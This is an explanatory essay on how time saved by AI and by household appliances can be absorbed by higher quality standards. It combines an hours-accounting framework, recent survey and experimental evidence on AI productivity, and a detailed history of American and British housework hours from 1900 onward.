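# Rising quality standards and the productivity gains from AI

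## Where a saved hour of work can go

Labour-saving technology lets people do the same work in less time. Washing machines do this for laundry, spreadsheets for calculations, and generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) for a growing share of office work. Someone who can now write a report in five hours instead of ten may go home early, start a second report, or spend the other five hours improving the first.

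That last possibility gets the least attention, but it bears on the debates over how many jobs AI will displace and how fast it will change the economy. A forecaster who turns every saved hour into a fraction of a lost job assumes that people will keep expecting the same quality of report. If they start to expect better reports, workers will spend some of the saved hours producing them.

A stronger, popular claim is that labour-saving technology does not save labour at all. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan made the best-known version of this claim, about household appliances. But in *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, she also reasoned that the appliances must save something, since Americans keep paying for them. Testing the claim first requires an account of where saved time can go.

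### Six destinations

Take a team that writes 100 reports a year at 10 hours each, 1,000 hours in all. AI doubles the work the team does in an hour, so 500 hours would now suffice. The other 500 can go to:

- fewer hours or jobs: everyone works half as long, or the firm keeps half the staff;
- more units: the same people write 200 reports;
- a higher standard: they write 100 reports with twice the work in each;
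- other tasks: they write the same 100 reports and spend the rest of the year visiting clients;
- rest: they take longer breaks;
- wasted effort: they correct the AI's mistakes, or polish pages that nobody reads.

Workers who use AI describe most of these uses of saved time. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea and found that recent users had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. Those who saved more time did not produce more, with a correlation of 0.008 between time saved and output. Suh and Oh conclude that much of the saved time went into rest at work, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time. By contrast, Futurism reported that in research by the economist Anders Humlum, more than 80% of workers said they used saved time for more work, and under 10% said they took time off. People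 may be more willing to report extra work than time off.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) includes accounts of people using AI to take on other tasks and meet higher standards. Among users of its Claude model who mentioned productivity, 48% described a wider scope, meaning work they had not done before, and 40% described speed. Those who described better quality often meant more thorough checks of code or contracts. The respondents were volunteers with personal accounts, and Claude itself classified their answers, so the percentages show what keen users mention rather than how an average worker spends an hour. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* describes companies that lose the saved time to rework and quality problems because nobody decided how to use it.

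### The accounting

A standard is the amount and quality of work that people expect in one unit of output, such as one clean shirt, one report or one software release. With that word in hand, a single line covers the arithmetic:

hours = units × work per unit ÷ work done per hour

Units are the items being counted, here reports. Work per unit is the quality standard, and it has to be measured on a fixed scale, such as the number of hours the unit would take with the old tools. Work done per hour is then the number of old-tool hours of work the team completes in one actual hour. It equals 1 before AI arrives and 2 afterwards. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot explain why anything happened. It is useful because anyone who says hours did not fall has to say which term changed.

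Suppose a team used to write 100 reports at 10 hours each, and AI doubles the work it does per hour. If the team now writes 20% more reports, each with 50% more work in it, it needs 120 × 15 ÷ 2 = 900 hours, a tenth less than before.

Absorption is the use of a productivity gain for more or better output, so that hours fall less than they could have. The absorption share measures it as the part of the possible saving that did not become fewer hours:

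absorption share = (actual hours − hours that would suffice) ÷ (old hours − hours that would suffice)

For the team this is (900 − 500) ÷ (1,000 − 500), or 80%.

| Case | Reports | Work per report, in old-tool hours | Work done per hour | Hours | Absorption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | – |
| AI, same output | 100 | 10 | 2 | 500 | 0% |
| 20% more reports | 120 | 10 | 2 | 600 | 20% |
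| 50% more work in each | 100 | 15 | 2 | 750 | 50% |
| Both | 120 | 15 | 2 | 900 | 80% |

The higher standard alone absorbs half of the possible saving and leaves the team at 750 hours. The separate effects of the higher standard and the 20 extra reports add up to 70% of the saving. Together they absorb 80%, because the extra reports also have to meet the higher standard, which takes another 50 hours. In any such case, the share absorbed equals the percentage growth in total work (units × work per unit) divided by the percentage growth in work done per hour. Here that is 80% divided by 100%, or 80%.

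Paid hours also don't fall when workers spend saved time on rest or wasted effort. An estimate based on payroll hours therefore gives only the maximum share of saved time that could have gone into more and better output.

The share can pass 100%, in which case people work longer than before they had the tool. Energy economists use a similar measure, called rebound, for fuel. *AI and the Extended Workday* uses time diaries from 2004 to 2023, which record a person's day activity by activity, and links higher AI exposure to longer work hours and less leisure. AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. It does not show whether anyone in the occupation uses AI, so the finding is only a hint that the share passes 100%.

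How much the number of units grows depends largely on buyers. Economists measure their response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought changes when the price changes by 1%. If AI makes a report 1% cheaper to write, its price also falls by 1%, and the quality standard doesn't change, then hours of work rise when the elasticity is above 1, because buyers want over 1% more reports, and fall when it is below 1.

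### How much there is to absorb

A doubling keeps the arithmetic simple, but most measured gains from AI are smaller. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual productivity gain on a task at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces, with outliers at both ends.

A 2026 speech published by the BIS, a bank for central banks, includes two much-cited results. In one experiment, access to ChatGPT cut the time for mid-level professional writing by 40% and raised the quality of the text by 18%. In the other result, more than 5,000 customer support agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average once they had an AI assistant. The 40% and 15% figures are not directly comparable, because a 40% cut in time means 67% more work per hour. The gain is larger still if the better text would have taken longer to write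 without ChatGPT. The Decoder cites three field experiments in which software developers with AI completed about 26% more tasks.

Some results fall outside the usual range. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, had earlier found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20% on work done between February and June 2025. It started a larger experiment that August but lost confidence in the data because a growing number of developers would not take part if it meant working without AI. METR thinks their absence probably makes the measured speedup too low. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which product managers saved time on the less complex tasks and designers only on the most complex one. Most of the experiments behind the usual range used tools from 2025 or earlier, and later models are a good deal stronger, so for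 late 2026 the range is more likely too low than too high.

Averaged across a whole workforce, the time saved is only a few per cent of work hours. Americans' own estimates, in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, imply that generative AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% by the second quarter of 2026. For the euro area, Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) describes European Central Bank research which found that the median user saves three hours a week. Only 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it, so the saving across the economy is about 3.8% of hours.

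These numbers fit the experiments better than they seem to. In the American data, workers used AI in only 6.3% of their hours. If all the time saved came from those hours, then for every 100 hours worked, 6.3 hours with AI replaced 8.5 hours without it, a productivity gain of about 35%.

Higher standards can also easily absorb a small productivity gain. If AI lets the team do 15% more work per hour, its 1,000 hours could fall to 870 at best. If each report then takes 10% more work, the total rises to 957 hours and two-thirds of the saving is gone. With 20% more work per report, the team works longer than it did before AI. An extra round of checks on each report might be enough to cause this, even if nobody announces a new standard.

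### What the records leave out

Payroll systems record hours, and firms count reports, invoices and support tickets, but hardly anyone records how much work goes into each one. If the team spends all 500 spare hours on making its reports better, the firm's books show 1,000 hours and 100 reports. They show the same if the hours go to client visits, rest or waste.

This makes it easy to overlook cases where higher standards have absorbed the saved time. It also lets people attribute flat hours to rising standards without checking, since nothing in the books would disprove the claim. Flat hours are not evidence of a higher standard unless somebody has looked at the work itself.

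Most research also misses changes in quality. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of AI and programmers' productivity. Nine measured the time to complete a task, four counted commits (saved batches of changes to code) and one counted lines of code. A commit with careful tests counts the same as a careless one, and a programmer can raise the count by splitting one job into two commits. Some researchers grade the output, and Tom Coupé's meta-analysis of 45 papers covers both the quantity and the quality of work, but quality grades cannot be converted into hours.

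Surveys can also miss improvements in quality. Suh and Oh asked workers to rate their current volume of output against 100 before AI. The report-writing team would answer 120, although the work it does has risen to 180. So some of the missing output in Korea could have taken the form of higher quality. More rest is the better-supported explanation, because Suh and Oh measured it. But the rise of 1.3 percentage points looks too small to account for a saving of 3.8%, so some of the saved time may have gone elsewhere.

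Even a question about saved time is ambiguous. Members of the team could truthfully answer 900 hours, because their 120 longer reports took 900 hours and would have taken 1,800 with the old tools. They could also truthfully answer 100 hours, because their total for the year fell by that much. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a related difficulty. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, about one in six of the tasks they did with AI took longer than before. Epoch AI suggests that using the tool may be slow, or that workers may be doing more of the task or a better version of it, but the survey answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

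*The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization by Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), concludes that time savings of a few per cent have not yet led to higher measured output, earnings or employment. National statistics, too, have trouble counting better work as more work, so measured output may miss some gains in quality.

### Three claims to keep apart

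People who say that technology raises standards are usually making three claims that each need their own evidence: that standards rose, that the technology caused the rise, and that the rise was worthwhile.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) write in *Position* that organisations now expect significantly more of software engineering than they did before AI. That could mean more features, better features, or both. Only better features would be a higher standard in the sense used here.

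The history of housework is a warning against assuming that labour-saving machines cause standards to rise. Hours stayed long while machines spread, but standards of cleanliness may have risen for other reasons. Horrell and Humphries (2026), in *‘Elbow grease and yellow soap’*, find that the housework hours of ordinary British women rose substantially between the late eighteenth and the mid-twentieth century, while the technology in most homes stayed the same. Women met rising standards with more labour, not with time freed by machines. Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, argues that new knowledge about how disease spreads persuaded households that their health depended on cleaning. Mokyr also grants that people may do more of a task once it takes less effort, so machines may have contributed. Separating the two causes would require comparing, for instance, homes that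 had learned about germs but had no appliances with homes that had both.

The third claim is about value, and it can be false even when the other two are true. Mokyr's model has a term for how strongly a household believes that a good, and the housework that goes with it, affects health. The term is 0 if the household sees no effect and 1 if it judges the effect correctly. Above 1, the household exaggerates the benefit and cleans more than is worthwhile, giving up leisure or other goods that would have benefited it more. The report-writing team can make the same mistake. Its higher standard takes an extra 250 hours a year at the original number of reports, and neither the hours nor the reports show whether readers get that much benefit.

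The people who benefit from extra work are not always the ones who do it. In Horrell and Humphries's account, wives did the extra housework, and their husbands and children gained from it. So did employers, who got healthier workers, and the state, which found it cheaper to exhort mothers than to build drains.

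## Housework from 1900 to 1965: new machines, similar hours

The claim that labour-saving technology saves no labour rests mainly on research into American housework. Most American homes acquired electricity, running water and powered appliances between 1900 and 1950. Yet full-time housewives seem to have worked about as long in the 1960s as in the 1920s.

Vanek (1974), in *Time Spent in Housework*, compared twelve early US studies with a national survey from 1965 and found no decline in the housework hours of women without paid jobs. She also found that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances worked as long as women without them. The twelve came from a set of studies, funded by the US government under the Purnell Act of 1925, that collected week-long time diaries from more than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*,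 reanalysed the original diaries and reject her conclusion.

Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, went back to most of the early reports. "Home production" is unpaid work that a household could pay someone else to do, so it includes childcare and shopping as well as cooking and cleaning. Her breakdown by task gives these weekly hours:

| Task | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
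|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and upkeep of the home | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Looking after clothes | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after people | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Households in all three groups had just over four people on average, so changes in family size don't explain the steady total. Compared with town housewives in the 1920s, those in 1965 spent eight fewer hours on food and clothing, partly because they could buy more of both ready-made. Most of that time went to looking after people, shopping, managing the household and travelling, which together took over seven hours more. Cleaning still took nine or ten hours, although 70% of homes had a vacuum cleaner by 1960.

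### Cowan's three machines

In her 1983 book *More Work for Mother*, Cowan argued that household machines mainly replaced work done by men, children and servants, while standards of cleanliness kept rising. In her article in Invention & Technology, she uses the vacuum cleaner, the washing machine and the car as examples.

Early vacuum cleaners were heavy. One home economist strapped a device for measuring metabolism to a student's back and found that vacuuming a carpet took more energy than sweeping it with a hard broom. But the machine cleaned better, because much of the dust that a broom stirs up settles again a foot or two away. In well-off homes, the vacuum cleaner arrived as maids were leaving, and the wife took over their cleaning. Cowan's totals work out at about 91 servants per thousand households in 1910 and 58 in 1920. Most families had no maid, but as they moved into larger homes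 and bought carpets, they began to vacuum every week or even every day instead of beating the rugs twice a year.

The washing machine also brought work back into the home. Many households, including some very poor ones, had employed a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. Once a household owned a machine, the housewife did the washing herself. Families also began to wash more. Men gave up removable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing. Housewives changed two sheets a week instead of one, and teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every week. The average time for laundry was 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Cowan writes that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had.

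The figures show fairly clearly that larger loads absorbed time the washing machine could have saved, but they don't quite show that the loads absorbed all of it. For that, hours would have had to stay level while the weight of laundry rose tenfold. The hours figures end in 1964, the weight figure is for the 1980s, and housework fell in between. Cowan calls the larger loads a rise in the standard of cleanliness, which is right if the unit of output is one family kept in clean clothes for a week, but if the unit is one clean shirt, the family had more units. The absorption share is the same either way.

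Clothing care in Ramey's breakdown, which includes sewing and mending as well as laundry, fell from about 11.5 hours a week to 6.9. Cowan's figures show no drop in laundry time. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the decline came from women making and mending fewer clothes. Needlework would have fallen from more than five hours a week in the 1920s to less than one in the 1960s.

The car shifted work from shops and tradesmen to housewives. By 1930 there were 26 million registered cars for about 30 million American households, and businesses were finding they could stop delivering. The grocer, the butcher and eventually the doctor stopped coming to the house. Cowan quotes an expert on time use who estimated in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. Most of this driving didn't get families better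 groceries. Customers were doing unpaid work that delivery workers had done for wages, so counting only housewives' hours misses the paid labour that retailers saved.

### Ramey's estimates back to 1900

Critics of Vanek pointed out that the women in the early studies were not typical of the country. The economist Glen Cain, for instance, suggested that the busiest women would have been least likely to take part. Ramey answers that people who respond to time-use surveys tend to be busier than those who don't. But she agrees that the samples need adjusting, and she adjusts them using an Oregon researcher's study from the 1920s.

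The researcher, Maud Wilson, had collected diaries from more than 500 housewives. The individual records no longer exist, but Wilson left hundreds of tables that group the women by the number and ages of their children, where they lived and how long they had gone to school. Ramey used 25 of these groups, with 442 women in all, to estimate how a housewife's hours varied with her circumstances:

weekly hours = 44.1 + 1.9 for each child + 16.9 if the youngest was under one + 6.9 if the youngest was between one and five + 6.1 if she had never attended high school

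She then applied this equation to national averages for married women without jobs. Between 1900 and 1960, their average number of children fell from 1.94 to 1.51, the share with a baby under one fell from 13% to 11%, the share whose youngest child was between one and five fell from 31% to 27%, and the share with no high-school education fell from an estimated 95% to 32%. The equation gives about 58 hours of housework a week for 1900 and 52.5 for 1960. More schooling accounts for 3.9 hours of the decline, and changes in the number and ages of children account for most of the rest.

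Ramey had less evidence for other groups. According to diaries from the 1920s, husbands did two or three hours of housework a week, and she assumed men had done no more than that in 1900, when their paid workweek was longer. The figures for 1965 come from a nationally representative survey.

| Year | Married housewives | All women aged 18–64 | All men aged 18–64 | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
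| 1900 | 58.0 | 46.8 | 3.9 | 24.7 |
| 1920 | 55.6 | 44.5 | 3.9 | 23.6 |
| 1940 | 52.5 | 41.9 | 7.7 | 24.9 |
| 1960 | 52.5 | 41.2 | 10.4 | 26.3 |
| 1965 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 11.2 | 26.5 |

Women's average housework time fell by about six hours between 1900 and 1965, while men's rose by about seven. Overall, working-age adults did slightly more housework in 1965 than in 1900.

Ramey estimates housewives' hours before 1965 with an equation that has no term for appliances, so the gentle decline from 1900 to 1960 follows from her assumption that only children and schooling mattered. The assumption is credible because the equation's results are close to those of the 1965 survey. Fitted to data from the 1920s, the equation gives 52.5 hours a week for 1960, and the survey found 51.8 in 1965.

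Ramey also ran the test in reverse, estimating a similar equation from the 1965 survey and applying it to the women in Wilson's study. It predicted 51.8 hours a week, compared with the 52.7 recorded in their diaries. So a housewife with the same family and schooling worked about as long in 1965 as in the 1920s, even though most of the big appliances had arrived in between.

There is much less evidence for the years before the 1920s. The main check on Ramey's estimates is a survey of 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914, in which housewives estimated that they worked 56 hours a week, compared with Ramey's figure of 56.7 for 1910. The size of the decline from 1900 is also uncertain, because the estimate depends heavily on the effect of schooling. In the 1965 data, housewives without high school worked only about 1.5 hours longer than others, and the margin of error is larger than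 that difference. Projecting back with the 1965 equation would give a fall of about 2.7 hours from 1900 to 1960, half the fall that the 1920s equation gives.

### How others got a large fall or a rise

Some economists believed that housework had fallen dramatically by the 1960s. Most of them relied on Stanley Lebergott, whose figures imply a drop of about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced this to Lebergott's use of the wrong table in the dissertation that reported the same Pennsylvania survey. That table gave a total of 102 hours a week for everyone who worked in the home, including servants and other relatives. The housewife's own 56 hours were on the next page. Lebergott's other source, the reformer Charlotte Perkins Gilman, had made up her figures for a hypothetical example.

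Popular accounts often make the opposite error of saying that hours rose. According to the You On AI Field Guide's entry *More Work for Mother*, Cowan showed that appliances "consistently increased" women's hours of domestic labour, but the same entry puts homemakers in the 1960s at about the same hours as their grandmothers. Cowan's title probably contributes to the confusion. Mokyr cites estimates that rise from 52 hours early in the century to 56 in the late 1960s, but thinks the numbers are so uncertain that the "more" in the title should be read as "not less". Ramey's adjusted figures for housewives show a small fall. Hours did rise for men in general and for some women, such as wives who lost a maid.

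### Why the hours stayed level

The loss of servants partly explains why hours stayed similar. Ramey estimates that servants' work, averaged over all households, fell from eight hours a week in 1900 to one hour by 1950. Immigration restrictions had cut off much of the supply of servants. A wife in Muncie, Indiana, told researchers in the 1920s: "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

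The total labour going into a home, including servants' work, seems to have fallen by more than the housewife's own hours did between 1900 and 1950. On Ramey's figures, a home with a full-time housewife, an employed husband and the average amount of hired help used about 69 hours of housework a week in 1900 (58 hers, 3 his and 8 by servants) and about 61 in 1950. This count is rough because it leaves out children's work, and families were also getting smaller. A wife who took over a maid's work with a machine may have kept the house only as clean as before, so the shift of work from maid to wife is not evidence of a higher standard.

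The loss of servants also cannot explain why housework hours stayed level in homes that never had servants. In the Department of Agriculture's study of the 1920s and early 1930s, 90% of rural households had no hired help. Farm housewives averaged about 52 hours of housework a week in that study, 52 in another from 1936 and 53 in one from 1953, so something else must have taken up whatever time their new equipment saved.

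Mokyr argues that what people learned about disease also helps explain why housework hours stayed similar. Between 1880 and 1900, scientists identified about one disease-causing organism a year. Illness had seemed a matter of fate, but now a careful housewife could prevent it and could be blamed for it. Schools taught domestic science, and health visitors went into working-class kitchens. In 1927 the American soap industry set up a Cleanliness Institute, which gave schools storybooks and teaching guides about the danger of germs. Later discoveries about vitamins made mothers responsible for a balanced diet as well.

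Much of this advice was sound. Mokyr and Stein (1996), in *Science, Health, and Household Technology*, point out that deaths from infectious disease had fallen substantially before doctors had antibiotics, and they credit households with part of the decline. But some of the advice was excessive, and housewives laboured to sterilise pots that only needed washing. Experts also greatly overstated the danger of household dust. Mokyr suspects that families cleaned too much, but finds the excess hard to measure.

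The British evidence supports the idea that standards can rise without machines. Horrell and Humphries put women's domestic labour at around 6 hours a day before 1850 and 12 to 14 hours from 1850 to 1933. Even in 1948, only 4% of British households had a washing machine and 2% a refrigerator. The study has 46 observations, drawn from sources as different as court records and social surveys, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Along with concern about germs, school and shift work added to the housework. Children had to arrive at school clean and came home for lunch at noon, while fathers on shift work needed meals at other times.

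Mokyr's account best fits the decades before the 1920s, for which Ramey has almost no diaries. Ramey assumes that a housewife in 1900 worked as long as a similar woman in the 1920s, so her estimates would not show it if fear of germs had added several hours a week in between. The account fits the period after the Second World War less well, because antibiotics made infections far less dangerous but American housewives still worked about as long in 1965. Habit may explain this. Mokyr notes that women may have kept to the principles they learned from their mothers or at school.

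Knowledge about germs is technology in Mokyr's broad sense of the word, and it raised standards, but it saved no labour. It gave people a reason to do more housework whether or not they owned a machine, so it does not support the claim that labour-saving technology creates the extra work.

### When a cheaper machine leads to more housework

That claim needs a different mechanism, in which the machine itself leads people to want more. Ramey's model contains one. A household gets satisfaction from goods it buys, from things it produces at home, such as meals and clean clothes, and from leisure. It makes the home-produced goods with a combination of appliances and its own time. Solving her equations gives a short formula:

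hours of housework = available time × v × (1 − s)

Here v is the weight the household gives to home-produced goods, and s is the share of appliances in the full cost of producing those goods, with the household's own hours valued at the wage they could earn. With 100 hours available, v = 0.6 and s = 0.1, the household does 54 hours of housework.

When appliances become cheaper, the household buys more of them. The effect on hours of housework depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily appliances replace labour. It is the percentage by which the ratio of appliances to hours rises when appliances become 1% cheaper relative to wages.

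- Above 1, the household buys so many more appliances that their share of the cost rises. If it goes from 10% to 20%, housework falls to 48 hours.
- At exactly 1, the share and the hours stay the same.
- Below 1, the share falls even though the household owns more appliances. If it drops to 5%, housework rises to 57 hours.

Ramey's own estimate for 1900 to 2005 is 0.8, which would mean that cheaper appliances slightly increased housework. She treats the estimate as only suggestive because of its statistical weaknesses. Her main point is that steady hours are not a paradox, since standard economics allows hours to rise, fall or stay the same.

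The formula also depends on the assumption that a household always devotes the same share of its resources to home-produced goods, so its price elasticity of demand for clean clothes and meals is 1. A family content with the old amount of laundry would spend the time saved on leisure or paid work, and its hours of housework would fall.

Of these explanations, only this one involves labour-saving technology raising standards. A clean sheet takes less work, so the family changes its sheets more often. Cowan describes the same effect with laundry and carpets. She adds that much of the change consisted of poorer families reaching a level of comfort that richer ones had long enjoyed with the help of servants.

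It is hard to show that this happened on a large scale, because nobody measured how much cleaner homes became. Ramey infers that the output of housework must have risen significantly, since households put in about the same hours with far more equipment. Her inference is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why households wanted more, and her model can't separate the effect of easier cleaning from the effect of fear of germs.

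Comparing homes with and without modern conveniences in the same period gives slightly better evidence of their effect. In Wilson's data from the 1920s, electricity and plumbing made no difference to a housewife's hours, with a margin of error of about 3.6 hours either way. A 1943 study of 80 white and 80 Black housewives in small Mississippi towns found that both groups spent around 53 hours a week on housework, although most of the Black families had no water supply in the house.

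These comparisons are consistent with people using better equipment to do more. But families with running water were usually richer, and may have had larger homes and stricter habits before they got plumbing. In that case, the plumbing saved them time that the comparison doesn't show. A better test would follow the same families before and after they got water or electricity.

The hours of employed wives also suggest that some housework was optional. A study of 69 employed wives in Rhode Island in 1935 found that they spent 25 hours a week on housework, using the equipment of the time. Full-time housewives spent about 52. Some of the employed wives probably had fewer children or more help, so the gap overstates how much a typical housewife could have cut. Even so, it is hard to believe that keeping a family fed and healthy required all 52 hours. Mokyr draws a similar conclusion from more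 recent households, where employed women do much less housework than housewives without any known harm to their families' health.

### Did appliances send women out to work?

The 2005 paper "Engines of Liberation", by the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu, argues that appliances freed women from housework and so allowed them to take paid jobs. If this is right, appliances did save time, and women used it for paid work.

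Ramey thinks her figures rule this out for the period up to 1965, because the total time that men and women spent on housework barely changed. Her case is strong against the idea that machines freed a large block of time, but weaker for women alone, whose average fell by six hours. However, the share of women with jobs doubled between 1900 and 1960, from 20% to 41%, and employed women did about half as much housework as other women, so the fall may have been as much a result of women taking jobs as a cause of it.

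Cowan makes the more modest claim that most women took jobs because their families needed the money, and that machines let them keep house after a day's work without ruining their health. Loading a washing machine is much less tiring than scrubbing sheets by hand, even if the week's laundry takes just as long. Vaccines and antibiotics also helped, because a child with pneumonia had once needed up to six months of bed rest and someone at home to provide care.

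## Evidence that household technology did save time

Although housewives' total hours stayed about the same until 1965, the work shifted from meals and clothes towards children, shopping and driving. Gershuny and Harms see this shift as evidence that household technology did save time. They used original records of the 1920s diaries, which earlier researchers had known only from published tables.

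### The recovered diaries

The US Department of Agriculture surveyed more than 1,500 farm and town women about how they spent their time. Anne Effland, a social scientist at the department, located some of the records in the National Archives. Harms and Gershuny recovered records for 566 of the women, mainly from New York, California and Michigan, and describe them in *85 Years of US Women's Time Use* (2013). Each record is a summary that department staff compiled from a woman's week-long diary, showing the minutes she spent on each of 60 activities. The original records of studies in eight other states were still missing.

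The summaries included names and addresses, so Harms and Gershuny could look the women up on the genealogy site Ancestry.com. They matched about 94% of the records to the US census, mostly those of 1920 and 1930. From the census they learned how many children lived at home and how old they were, whether the household had servants or lodgers, and what the husband did for a living. About a third of the "farm" women turned out not to live on a farm.

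Their comparison with later surveys gives these minutes a day for rural married women:

| Activity | 1920s | 1975 | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and cleaning | 271 | 168 | 108 |
| Laundry | 48 | 25 | 25 |
| Care of children and adults | 35 | 59 | 88 |
| Shopping | 23 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 377 | 330 | 301 |

Total time spent on cooking, cleaning and laundry fell by 186 minutes a day, from 319 to 133. Time spent on care and shopping rose by 110 minutes, which offset about 60% of the fall. The 2016 article also describes a continuing decline in cooking and cleaning, partly offset by more childcare and shopping.

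Gershuny and Harms also used an Oaxaca decomposition to examine why the hours changed. This method splits the difference between two averages into a part due to changed circumstances, such as smaller families or more women with jobs, and a part due to people in the same circumstances behaving differently. The second part, which they call behavioural, accounted for most of the change, and they attribute it partly to labour-saving technology.

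The method cannot support that attribution, because the behavioural part is whatever the measured circumstances leave unexplained. It includes the effects of washing machines, but also those of tinned food, ready-made clothes and any change in how clean people wanted their homes to be.

### Two objections to the constant-hours finding

Gershuny and Harms object that the constant-hours finding rests on a total that combines housework with care and shopping. A vacuum cleaner can't shorten a trip to the dentist with a child, so a total that includes such trips is a poor test of whether it saves time. The sociologist Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, concludes that whether housework time fell depends on how housework is defined, and that time spent on cooking, dishwashing and laundry clearly fell.

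Ramey's breakdown by task supports the claim that household technology saved time. Food, cleaning and clothes took less time in 1965 than in the 1920s, while time spent on other unpaid work grew by about as much. Both sides therefore agree that these chores took less time, but they disagree about whether time counts as saved if the same woman spends it on other unpaid work.

Their other objection is that women with less housework may have left for paid work, leaving housewives who had more to do. The average among housewives could then hold steady even if every woman's housework took less time. Suppose five housewives do 40 hours of housework a week and five do 60, an average of 50. New machines then save each of them five hours, and three of the women with less to do take jobs. The seven remaining housewives average about 49 hours, so a survey of housewives would show almost none of the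 saving.

This objection is weaker against Ramey than against Vanek, because Ramey compared housewives with the same schooling and the same number and ages of children and still found similar hours. But she couldn't adjust for burdens that nobody recorded, such as a large house, a sick parent or a fussy husband. Gershuny and Harms avoid the problem by counting all rural married women, with or without jobs.

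The dates explain much of the remaining disagreement. The constant-hours series ends in 1965, and the next point in the rural comparison is 1975. Between those years, according to Ramey, the time working-age women spent on home production fell by nine hours a week. This was the steepest decline in the diary records, and it was ending when Vanek published her finding of no decline in 1974.

The samples differ as well. The four activities in the rural comparison add up to 44 hours a week in the 1920s, while Ramey's farm housewives worked about 52. Ramey counts a woman as a housewife only if she did fewer than 10 to 12 hours of other work a week, and some of the recovered diarists probably did more farm work than that. Location may also matter, since a report quoted on the USDA's page about its time-use studies describes Rhode Island women who worked nearly three hours a week longer than the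 average in the department's survey. Records mainly from three states could easily differ from the national figure by a few hours a week, but that is hardly enough to explain a fall of three hours a day in cooking, cleaning and laundry.

### The fall after 1965

The decline in housework after 1965 is much better documented than earlier changes, because surveys from that year onwards are nationally representative. Women aged 25 to 64 did 30 hours of housework a week in 1965, not counting childcare and shopping. They did 23.7 hours in 1975, 19.7 in 1985 and 16.2 in 2009–10, so about three-quarters of the fall came in the first twenty years.

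Paid work is the most obvious cause of the fall in housework, but it can't be the whole explanation. Women who added an hour of paid work cut their housework by almost as much, yet women without jobs also cut back. *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure*, a study of diaries from 1965 to 2010, found that household work fell by 16.6 hours a week for women without jobs and by 6.8 hours for women with them. If the women with the lightest household workloads kept leaving for paid work, the fall among comparable housewives was even larger.

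Families also got smaller after the baby boom, which reduced cooking and washing as well as childcare. In *Historical changes in the household division of labor*, Gershuny and Robinson (1988) adjusted for family size and employment in three American and three British surveys. In both countries, women in the 1980s did substantially less housework than women in equivalent circumstances in the 1960s.

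Men took over only a little of the work that women stopped doing. Between 1965 and 1985 men's housework doubled, from 4.9 hours a week to 9.8, but their time on core tasks such as cooking and cleaning rose by under two hours, while women's fell by more than ten.

Cooking changed the most. *Trends in US home food preparation and consumption* reports that 92% of women cooked on a given day in 1965–66, and those who did spent 113 minutes on it. By 2007–08, only 68% cooked, for 66 minutes. The average across all women fell by about an hour a day, from 104 minutes to 44, while men's average rose by eight minutes. Paid workers in restaurants and food factories probably now do much of the work that households stopped doing, so households saved more time than the economy as a whole did.

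The big fall came long after most homes had the main appliances, which is harder to explain. In the recovered diaries, laundry took 48 minutes a day, or 5.6 hours a week, close to Cowan's figure for 1925. By 1975 rural wives spent only 2.9 hours a week on it, less than half her figure for 1964. If the two series are comparable, laundry time halved in about a decade, when the washing machine was already familiar. Automatic machines, dryers and fabrics that need no ironing are likely causes, but these figures don't separate their effects.

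Another possibility is that the early machines saved time all along, but housewives used it for more frequent washing and cleaning until they took jobs, became less afraid of germs, or gave way to a generation with different habits. This would explain why hours of housework were level before 1965 and fell afterwards. It would mean that higher standards did absorb the time saved, but only temporarily. It would also mean that some standards fell after 1965, though that is a guess.

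### Homes with and without appliances

Trends over time can't isolate the effect of appliances, because so much else changed in the same decades. In *Appliances and their impact*, Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) pointed out that both sides in the dispute over Vanek had used the passage of time as a proxy for appliance ownership, without knowing which homes had appliances. Bittman and his co-authors instead used a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both how people spent their time and which appliances they had. They compared women with and without appliances and concluded that domestic technology rarely reduces women's unpaid work and sometimes adds to it.

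Gershuny (2004), in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work*, replied that they had mistaken differences between households for changes over time. Bigger homes and families make more work and give people more reason to buy machines. Suppose a dryer cuts a large family's housework from 24 hours a week to 21, while a couple in a flat needs only 18 hours and has no dryer. A survey comparing the two households would show the dryer's owners doing three more hours of housework a week, even though the dryer saves them three hours.

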